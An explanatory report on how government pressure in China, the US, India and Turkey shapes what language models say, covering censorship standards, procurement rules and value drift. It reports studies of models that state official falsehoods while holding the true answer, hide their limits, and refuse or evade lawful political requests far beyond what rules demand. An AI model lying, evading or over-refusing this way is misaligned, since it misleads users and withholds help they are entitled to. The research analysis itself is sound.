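# Political pressure on what AI models may call true, and the risk of value drift

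## What truthfulness, honesty and calibration mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then shape how it answers people in a second stage called post-training. They usually want it to be truthful and to say how sure it is. China forbids certain political content in AI services, and the United States government wants "ideological neutrality" from the models it buys. Whether a developer can meet both its own goals and these governments' demands depends on what words like "true", "honest" and "neutral" mean for a program, and people often use these words interchangeably.

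### One question, five replies

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked it how government policy in Xinjiang, a region in western China, has affected the cultural traditions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who live there. The model replied that the government had "always been committed to protecting and promoting" those traditions. When the researchers changed the prompt format, the same model described restrictions on the Uyghur language in education and public life.

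Other models avoid such questions. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, apologized and refused to answer a request about Tiananmen Square. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. One reply about internet censorship stated that the government manages the internet lawfully but left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

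So the Xinjiang question has at least five possible replies. The wordings below are illustrations.

| Reply | Example | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | "The authorities have restricted the Uyghur language in schools and public life." | Kept | Kept |
| Open refusal | "I can't answer that question." | Nothing asserted | Kept, unless the model gives a misleading reason |
| Evasion | "Xinjiang is famous for its music, dance and festivals." | Kept | Broken if it passes for an answer |
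| False balance | "Some report restrictions, others say the traditions are flourishing." | Kept, sentence by sentence | Broken: the evidence appears evenly divided |
| Official falsehood | "The government has always protected these traditions." | Broken | Broken if the model's own evidence points the other way |

Truthfulness means saying what is true, regardless of what goes on inside the model. Honesty means saying what one's own internal evidence supports and not creating false impressions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the first part of honesty. It calls a model's consistent answer to neutral questions its belief, *B*, which implies nothing about an inner life, and its reply under pressure its statement, *S*. A lie is a statement with *S* ≠ *B*, made so that the listener will accept *S*. Inaccuracy is a false *B*, so a model that has learned something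 false and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. The measure covers only outright falsehoods, so it misses misleading omissions and false balance built from true sentences.

The official falsehood about Xinjiang is probably a lie in this sense when it comes from Qwen3. Casademunt and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, yet sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. The researchers chose questions that produced this mixture, so their results don't show how often it happens. Other cases are less clear. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, it answered that he was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. No government prescribes that answer. The model may have withheld information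 it had learned, or its training documents may hardly have mentioned him, and a single reply isn't enough to tell which.

Refusal means declining to answer, openly or by changing the subject, so the evasion in the table is a refusal too. An open refusal asserts nothing about the topic, so it can't be untruthful about it, but the excuse can mislead. ChatGLM, another Chinese model, replied to Pan and Xu with an apology that it could "only provide objective information", which suggests that no objective information exists. Some apparent refusals aren't political. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often models refuse questions about political figures, and some of the "refusals" turned out to be statements that the model did not know the person.

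In most research, neutrality means treating opposing political views alike. In US federal policy, "ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The true answer about Xinjiang can be neutral in the first sense if the model holds every government to the same standard of evidence. False balance gives both sides equal room, so it looks more neutral than it is. A model is not neutral if it refuses to criticise one government but readily criticises another.

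### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, not of any single answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. A government then orders it not to answer 20 of the questions it knew best.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Answers after 20 refusals | Right | Share right |
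|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 95% | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 78 | 78% | 80 | 59 | 74% |

Before the order, confidence and results match in every row, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If it gave the same 100 answers but attached 78% to each one, it would still be perfectly calibrated, because 78 are right, but the user could no longer tell which answers are nearly certain and which are close to 50/50. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is zero in both cases. It averages the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. The Brier score differs between the two versions. It averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong,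 so lower is better. The first version scores 0.149 and the second 0.172. A model that attached 95% to everything would score 0.201, with a calibration error of 17 percentage points.

A model's wording can also mislead when its internal confidence matches its accuracy. The 70% row comes from an example in *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), in which a model gives 50 answers, 35 of them right, and states them all as fact. A reader who believes them all will be wrong 30% of the time, although the model's internal confidence of 70% was exactly right. DeVilling blames post-training, in which human raters tend to prefer an assured answer to a hedged one. He bases this argument on earlier studies, not a new experiment.

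The right half of the table shows the results when the model refuses to answer 20 questions. The share of right answers at each level of confidence is unchanged, and the calibration error is still zero, as long as the refused questions were no easier or harder than the others at the same confidence. But users have lost 19 correct answers. If all 20 questions concerned one government's conduct, a user who asks about many governments will hear about the misdeeds of every government except that one.

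Pan and Xu point out that the harm falls mainly on people who know little to begin with. Well-informed people often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, while others ask because they want to know the answer and may not notice that anything is missing. DeepSeek's model even refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

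Calibration figures include the official falsehoods a model repeats but not its refusals. If the model answered those 20 questions with false official statements at 95% confidence, only 19 of the 40 answers in the top row (48%) would be right. Only experiments can show whether political penalties also distort a model's confidence on other questions.

### An accurate model can be a poor witness to its own limits

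An evaluation for Dutch public bodies suggests that a good score on a test of facts shouldn't be treated as a sign of honesty. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models for the City of Amsterdam. They scored factuality and honesty separately because the city's experts had told them it was acceptable for a model to fail to answer, provided it was open about its limits.

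The researchers measured factuality by averaging scores on three multiple-choice tests of 100 questions each, covering general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and popular misconceptions. They used machine translations into Dutch and adjusted the scores for question difficulty. They measured honesty with 530 Dutch prompts that a model could not or should not simply answer. Various language models generated these from a set of examples, and the researchers checked, filtered and corrected them by hand. Some prompts called for up-to-date information, some left out necessary details, some rested on a false premise, and others called for narrow expertise or for something other than text. The honesty score is the share of prompts on which the model acknowledged the problem, as judged by three other language models. One prompt asked for the first female prime minister of the Netherlands, which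 has never had one. The Swiss model Apertus named Dries van Agt, a man, and corrected itself only later. The researchers marked the reply as dishonest.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but scored 0.14 on honesty. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 0.73 on factuality and 0.43 on honesty. Samson and colleagues call GPT-5's honesty score the lowest of all, but four smaller models score lower in their detailed results. Across all the models, the more accurate ones were, if anything, slightly more honest. The large gap between factuality and honesty appears among the newer, stronger models, and the researchers suspect that recent training rewards confident answers.

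The figure of 0.14 has limitations. The researchers switched off extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, which may have lowered the scores of models that rely on it. Nearly every model failed the prompts on narrow expertise, where the best score was 0.12, and this pulled all the averages down. The test also measures whether a model admits its limits, so a model can fail it without contradicting its own beliefs.

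Ren and colleagues tested models for lying in the strict sense, and they also found that accuracy does not guarantee honesty. They put each model in situations that gave it a reason to state something false, then compared its statements with its answers to neutral questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so these particular scores are out of date.

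### Where a norm can enter the system

A political norm can enter an AI system at five points. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) makes the distinction that matters most here, between what changes the model's weights and what developers add around them. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned.

Political pressure can first reach a model through its training data. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and matched 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents to media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and the share reached 24% among some that mention political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 such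 documents. Asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time. A state that controls its newspapers already controls part of the training data, so it can influence models without giving developers orders. A model that repeats a falsehood learned this way may still be honest, because the evidence inside the model has changed.

Next, in post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers. People or other models then judge pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the judges would prefer. Its scores guide further training. A state's demand can enter as a line in the judges' guidelines. The language model is never given that line, only the scores that result from it. Lin warns against thinking of the result as a removable mask on a neutral core, because post-training changes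 the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. If some of that knowledge survives, as it did in Qwen3, the official answer is dishonest as well as untrue.

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as "an interface, not an implementation". The text affects a model's behavior only once someone trains the model to follow it or gives it to the model as an instruction. Training can lag behind the text, and it can accidentally teach the model something else.

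A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. They can change it in minutes without retraining the model. An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model has written and can block or replace it. Lin describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as Taiwan. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found a higher refusal rate in the user interface of Google's Gemini than in other models, and attributed this to safety filters.

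A copy of a model's weights includes whatever the training data and post-training put there. It includes the specification only to the extent that training implemented it, and it leaves out the system prompt and the filter. In the best-documented case, DeepSeek-R1, Naseh and colleagues found that the model's restrictions persist when users run the weights on their own machines. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that other companies' models did not treat as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of these with stock official praise of China and openly refused the rest.

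Distillation, training a second model on a first model's answers, works differently from copying. DeepSeek distilled six smaller models from R1, and none censored more than 0.3% of the same prompts. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a similar result from the company CTGT, which distilled a model from one of DeepSeek's. The distilled model's output stated that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

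Outsiders see only the finished reply from a closed model. They generally can't tell whether a refusal comes from the weights, the system prompt or a filter, so they don't know whether a copy of the model would also refuse.

### Value drift and announced changes

Value drift is a gradual change in the norms a model acts on that nobody openly decided. It can happen across versions or spread from one topic to others. If a developer publishes a new rule on political questions and then trains its next model to follow it, that is not drift, even if the change is far larger, because people can read the rule and dispute it. OpenAI applies a similar idea within a single conversation. A user may override the model's defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, but only by an explicit instruction, and otherwise the defaults "shouldn't quietly drift".

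A developer's secret decision to give in to a government falls between an announced change and drift. Because the developer did not choose the change openly, it counts as drift if it comes in gradually. From outside, it can look exactly like an accident of training.

A model can also follow a norm that no one has claimed. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Its researchers asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for political criticism of various governments. The models refused 34% of requests aimed at countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those aimed at freer ones. The researchers were in Australia, where those restrictive laws did not apply. Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic, refused all five requests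 for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so the pattern is avoidable.

No developer is known to have adopted a rule like this. But the test only examines a model at one point in time. To establish drift, researchers would need to put the same questions to an earlier version, find that the answers differ, and find no published decision that explains the difference.

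### What a state can demand

Government demands on what models say come in five kinds, and one law can contain several of them.

- Silence. The model must refuse a set of questions. Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Pan and Xu quote, prohibits content "undermining national unity and social stability". For a cautious company, refusing is the simplest way to comply.
- An official answer. The model must affirm what the state prescribes or favours. The same article requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Where the official answer is false, the model can't comply and stay truthful.
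- Neutrality. The model must not favour a side. What this does to its answers depends on which of the two meanings the state has in mind, and on whether the sides disagree about values or about facts.
- Accuracy. The developer must answer for false statements. This coincides with truthfulness only while whoever judges the answers goes by the evidence. If officials decide what counts as accurate, it can turn into a demand for official answers.
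- Disclosure. The developer must reveal which norms it has built in, and where. A developer can meet this demand without changing a single answer.

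## State orders to refuse or to give official answers

China's government has turned its political demands on AI into written tests with pass marks. A model must refuse almost all questions in one set and almost none in another. The tests are based on a binding regulation from 2023.

### The duties in the 2023 regulation

Seven central government bodies in China, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), signed the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The regulation covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts anyone who develops a model without offering it to that public.

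Article 4 requires "core socialist values" and prohibits content including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, material "harming the nation's image", and "fake and harmful information". It also requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, but it has no rule for cases in which an accurate answer harms the nation's image.

Article 9 makes a provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever its model writes. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. These duties apply only to public services, and a company could filter its Chinese app without changing the model, but further training would change the model's weights.

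Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it.

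### The tests and their pass marks

The regulation doesn't give companies a way to check whether their models comply, but technical standards do. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

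Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including separatism, harm to the national image and "false and harmful information", and these closely follow Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 concern commercial violations, individual rights, and services with special requirements, such as medical advice.

A developer then builds a list of keywords and three banks of test questions. Both documents set the same minimum sizes and pass marks.

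| What the developer builds | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None; the developer uses it to filter data and check answers |
| Content questions | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 sampled questions contain none of the risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks | The model refuses at least 95% of 300 sampled questions |
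| Questions to answer | 500, covering 13 subjects | The model refuses at most 5% of 300 sampled questions |

The 13 subjects in the last row include China's political system, its history, its image and its "heroic martyrs". A developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything about Chinese politics, because the model may refuse at most 15 of a sample of 300 questions on these subjects. Its answers must also avoid the 31 risks. If an honest account of a historical event would harm the national image, and the event is in the bank of questions to answer, the model loses marks whether it refuses or gives that account.

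The standards also restrict training data. A developer must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means content with one of the first 29 risks. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of the training data, at least 96% must be free of such information. TC260's 2024 document also barred developers from training on information that the state has blocked, but the training-data section of the 2025 standard does not include this ban. Waight and colleagues showed that state media that remain in the data can also shape models.

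The rules on accuracy are much looser. Under GB/T 45654-2025, developers must bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and reduce errors, but there is no pass mark, and assessors only check that the developer has technical measures to improve accuracy. Gross inaccuracy is among the 31 risks, but only for services such as medical or financial information. "Mainstream perception" is also a poor standard of truth in a country where the state decides what the mainstream media may report.

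### What a developer must show before release

Under TC260's 2024 document, the developer assesses its service, or hires someone else to do it, and marks every provision as met, not met or not applicable. It must support each result with evidence or explain why the service failed the provision. If the developer does the assessment in-house, at least three people in responsible positions, including the company's legal representative, sign the report. The developer submits the report when it files its service with the authorities. A company that builds on someone else's model must choose one that is already on file.

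These documents have less legal force than the regulation. In the 2024 version, the pass marks are requirements, but the sizes of the question banks are recommendations that do not affect the overall result. The 2025 version is a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates. It keeps the 90% mark in its main text but moves the two refusal marks to an appendix "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both versions, says in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that it is unclear how far companies will follow them while rushing to release new models.

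Companies still have to complete the filing, and 611 services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. Developers write their own test questions, so passing may not prove much. But the regulator also runs its own checks. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of special CAC teams that audited models for "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. They also describe a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI that ran from April to July 2025. According to the regulator's own report, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

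### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu's study tested four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and one from DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an uncensored version of Llama 2). The 145 questions concerned events censored on social media in China, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The researchers asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

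In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the prompts, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". This method agreed with other evaluations more than 90% of the time, but it misses long, polite evasions.

The error rates are harder to interpret. An answer was "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. For example, an answer about the journalist Gao Yu had to mention her profession and her arrest. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, while Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were both 8.3%, within the 6–10% range of the American models. Baichuan's rate may be misleadingly low. If it is a share of all prompts, including the 60% that Baichuan refused, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.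 The scoring also agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so small differences mean little.

Some of these answers dispute the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China indicating that he is a democracy activist". It treated the lack of an official statement as a reason to doubt that he is one.

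Pan and Xu considered several explanations for the refusals other than the rules. The Chinese models refused somewhat less in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages, which suggests that Chinese training data was not the whole cause. The difference between the two groups shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before the 2023 regulation took effect, although its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

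The researchers conclude that government rules may be an important factor but warn that their study can't establish cause and effect. The study also shows little about the pass marks. The researchers tested three of the four Chinese models in 2023, before TC260 published its tests, so only DeepSeek's results could reflect those tests.

### The same request in different countries

A refusal rate doesn't show which feature of a request sets off the refusal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tried to isolate it. They tested ten models: four American, four Chinese, and two smaller ones whose weights anyone can download. Their main experiment has 216 political requests from an imaginary ordinary citizen, all of them lawful and non-violent, on 18 policy topics such as pension reform. They varied three things:

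- The place. The activity happens in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place. A request about Chengdu and Xi'an becomes one about Paris and Toulouse, or about the fictional Ashford and Northgate. Only the names of the cities and the government change.
- The potential for collective action. The user wants either to organise other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or to research and write something alone.
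- The political direction. The user either supports or opposes the government's policy.

The researchers chose the second variable because earlier work on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together, whatever side they were on. The table shows how often the models openly refused in English.

| Request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
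|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Acting alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models refused requests set in China 62 percentage points more often than otherwise identical requests set in a foreign democracy. Organising others added 27 points to the refusal rate, and opposing the government added 15. The models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. For non-political activities such as a charity book drive, which the researchers included as a check, organising others added only 8 points.

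These models refuse more than the censors' own logic would suggest, because a citizen who writes a criticism alone isn't organising anyone. The models seem able to make this distinction. When the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify the requests rather than fulfil them, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of the solo criticisms as non-mobilising. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests about organising people in China. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be cautious because the penalty is greater for answering too much than for refusing too much, but they can't rule out training data or general safety training as the cause. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals should discourage such caution, but it covers only questions that the developer has put in the question bank.

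When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising others was almost the same (29 points), but the effect of naming China fell to about 20 points, partly because the models evaded more. In Chinese, 23% of replies to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. When the researchers counted evasions as failures to help, the effect of naming China grew again but stayed smaller than in English. Counting only open refusals therefore underestimates the restrictions in Chinese, the language in which most of the affected people use these models.

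None of this proves that Chinese regulation caused the difference between the two groups of models. Liu and colleagues point out that developers in different countries also tend to differ in their training data, technical choices and safety training. The experiment shows that the word "Beijing" changes the answer, but not why. The American models also refused more when a request concerned China, although no Chinese regulator approves them. These refusals may be intended to protect users from arrest, or the models may have learned the caution from their training data. The Oversight Board's test of protest requests found a similar pattern.

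A separate comparison by country tested whether the Chinese models were especially strict about politics, by matching political requests with equally harmful nonpolitical ones. The results were weak. The gap between the two groups of models was 18 points larger for political requests, but randomly dividing the eight models into two groups would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out. The result for China and other countries is much firmer, because it compares each model with itself. AI systems coded the replies, and their coding closely matched that of human coders on a sample of 480. The coding of the Chinese-language replies is still preliminary.

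### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the figure comes from a set of "politically sensitive questions".

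The ratio alone doesn't show whether the problem is common, since four times a very small number can still be small. A later CAISI evaluation, published in December 2025, is more informative. It gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a "CCP alignment score", which is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with in an answer. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, as did DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Kimi's scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal, and it scored 7% in English, so an English-language test would have missed most of the effect.

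The score, as CAISI defines it, measures agreement, although CAISI describes it as a measure of censorship. A completely censored model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero. The scores also can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report, because CAISI added questions and narratives to the test between the two reports. DeepSeek has since released V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, so the 2025 figures describe older models.

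CAISI also has a stake in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The result may still be right, and Pan and Xu's independent study also found more inaccurate answers from DeepSeek. But the test was built around the Chinese government's narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat the US government's.

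### India and Turkey

Governments elsewhere have pressed developers without building a system of tests. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the country's internet rules after its Gemini model answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to report within 15 days on what they had done. After the industry protested, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the need for permission but still called for labels warning users that a model's output might be unreliable.

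An advisory is not a law, and lawyers doubted that the ministry could have enforced this one. It was informal pressure, but a company with many Indian users had good reason to take it seriously. If a developer responds by quietly making its model refuse questions about Modi, there is no public order for anyone to challenge.

In July 2025 a court in Ankara, Turkey, issued a binding order blocking access to some posts that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had written on the social network X. Prosecutors had objected that the posts insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, which is a crime in Turkey. The order applied only to those posts and did not depend on whether they were true. It left xAI to work out what, if anything, to change about Grok's future answers.

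### Refusal, evasion and falsehood under the Chinese tests

Of these governments, only China's has published rules detailed enough to show which kind of reply they reward. The next table shows whether each of four possible replies would help or hurt the developer's score under the scoring rules in the two standards.

| Reply | On a question to refuse | On a question to answer | In the content test |
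|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Helps | Hurts | Helps |
| Evasion | Unclear | Probably helps | Helps |
| Official falsehood | Hurts | Helps | Helps |
| True answer that harms the national image | Hurts | Helps | Hurts |

Evasive responses are hard to classify because neither standard defines a refusal. If a model responds to a question about a protest by praising the city's parks, the assessor has to decide whether it has refused. If the model is supposed to answer the question, the developer would prefer to count the response as an answer, and the developer may also be the assessor.

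The rules could in theory treat a falsehood as "false and harmful information" even when the state itself has asserted it, but this is unlikely. For questions in the bank of topics to refuse, the rules reward an open refusal, which can be honest. For politically awkward questions in the bank of topics to answer, they penalise refusal and reward an evasion or an official answer, even a false one. Where the model still holds the true answer, as Casademunt and colleagues found with Qwen3, the rules reward it for lying. Neither standard requires a model to tell the user that a topic is restricted.

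Models' behaviour only partly matches these incentives. Naseh and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 censored in English, it mostly gave official praise. But in Pan and Xu's Chinese-language test, a DeepSeek model refused more often than it gave a completely inaccurate answer.

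## "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in United States contracts

The US federal government sets requirements for AI models as a customer, and has no bank of questions that a model must refuse or answer. Since July 2025, its policy has been to buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Officials have since written several versions of what the principles require companies to do.

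### The executive order and its examples

President Donald Trump set out the principles in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which he signed on 23 July 2025.

- Truth-seeking. Models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
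- Ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The truth-seeking principle requires truthfulness rather than honesty, so a model can violate it without lying. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is close to a demand for calibration, although it applies to overconfidence but not to hedging when the evidence is clear.

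The order gives three examples of different kinds of failure, without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, which is a factual error. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races, which is unequal treatment, not a factual error. In the last example, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would reject that answer, but it is a moral judgment, so neither historical accuracy nor scientific inquiry can settle it.

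The order defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "truthful", "neutral" or "ideological dogmas". The nearest thing to a definition is a description of DEI in the opening section. That description includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which is plainly untruthful, but also the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists study unconscious bias, and a truthful model would have to report their results, including the evidence that common tests of it predict behaviour poorly. The order doesn't make clear whether explaining a concept counts as incorporating it. On the day he signed it, Trump said Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

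The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day. The plan instructs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that helps companies identify risks in their AI systems. Deleting a word from a voluntary guide doesn't make any model less accurate. It also isn't necessarily inconsistent to want truthful models while deleting "misinformation", since many Republicans regard the term as a pretext for censoring conservative opinion. But contracts can make compliance with the guide mandatory. The Energy Department, for example, now requires it for contractors' AI systems.

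### The documents vendors must hand over

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. On 11 December 2025, its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI", and most of the rest is about paperwork.

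An agency that buys a language model must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests
- guides for users
- a channel through which users can complain about outputs that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. Each agency also had until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for its staff to report violations. The memorandum does not explain how staff should recognise a violation.

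Agencies can request more if the planned use calls for it, for instance when the public will use the model. The optional list includes:

- anything the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy
- system prompts, particularly on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the types of output that filters restrict
- any training that took place outside the United States
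- the results and methods of tests for bias
- changes that a reseller has made to someone else's model

A developer that answered all of this would reveal most of the places where a political norm can enter its system, including prompts and filters that outsiders rarely see. Agencies are supposed to avoid asking for model weights.

The memorandum suggests using prompt pairs for the bias tests. A tester writes two requests that differ only in their political side, such as a speech for higher taxes and a speech for lower ones, and checks whether the replies are equally helpful. This works well when neither side is right or wrong. But if one prompt asks for evidence that the 2020 presidential election was stolen and the other asks for evidence that it wasn't, a truthful model will give a weak reply to the first and a strong reply to the second, and a careless tester will record the difference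 as bias.

Another item on the optional list covers changes that a developer made to comply with regulation from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". This would include changes made to pass the Chinese tests or to comply with European Union rules. As worded, it would also include changes made for US states, so a developer that had changed its model to satisfy a Colorado or California law might have to tell a federal buyer. On the day OMB issued the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targets such state laws. The list has no matching item for changes made to please the federal government.

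Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor must first have a reasonable period to correct it. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays to take the system out of service.

National security systems are exempt, although the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Free open-source models are also exempt, and agencies need only make their own checks before using one. This is a sizeable gap because DeepSeek-R1's restrictions are built into its weights. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the executive order has no expiry date.

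### How agencies wrote the principles into contracts

In May 2026 a Department of Energy letter to its contracting officers turned a policy mostly about documents into a duty about how AI systems behave. Its standard contract clause requires that a system's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The executive order prohibits manipulation by developers, but the Energy clause covers the effect of an answer, and almost any true statement on a disputed subject disadvantages somebody's viewpoint. The clause also lacks the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. The duty is lifted only when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

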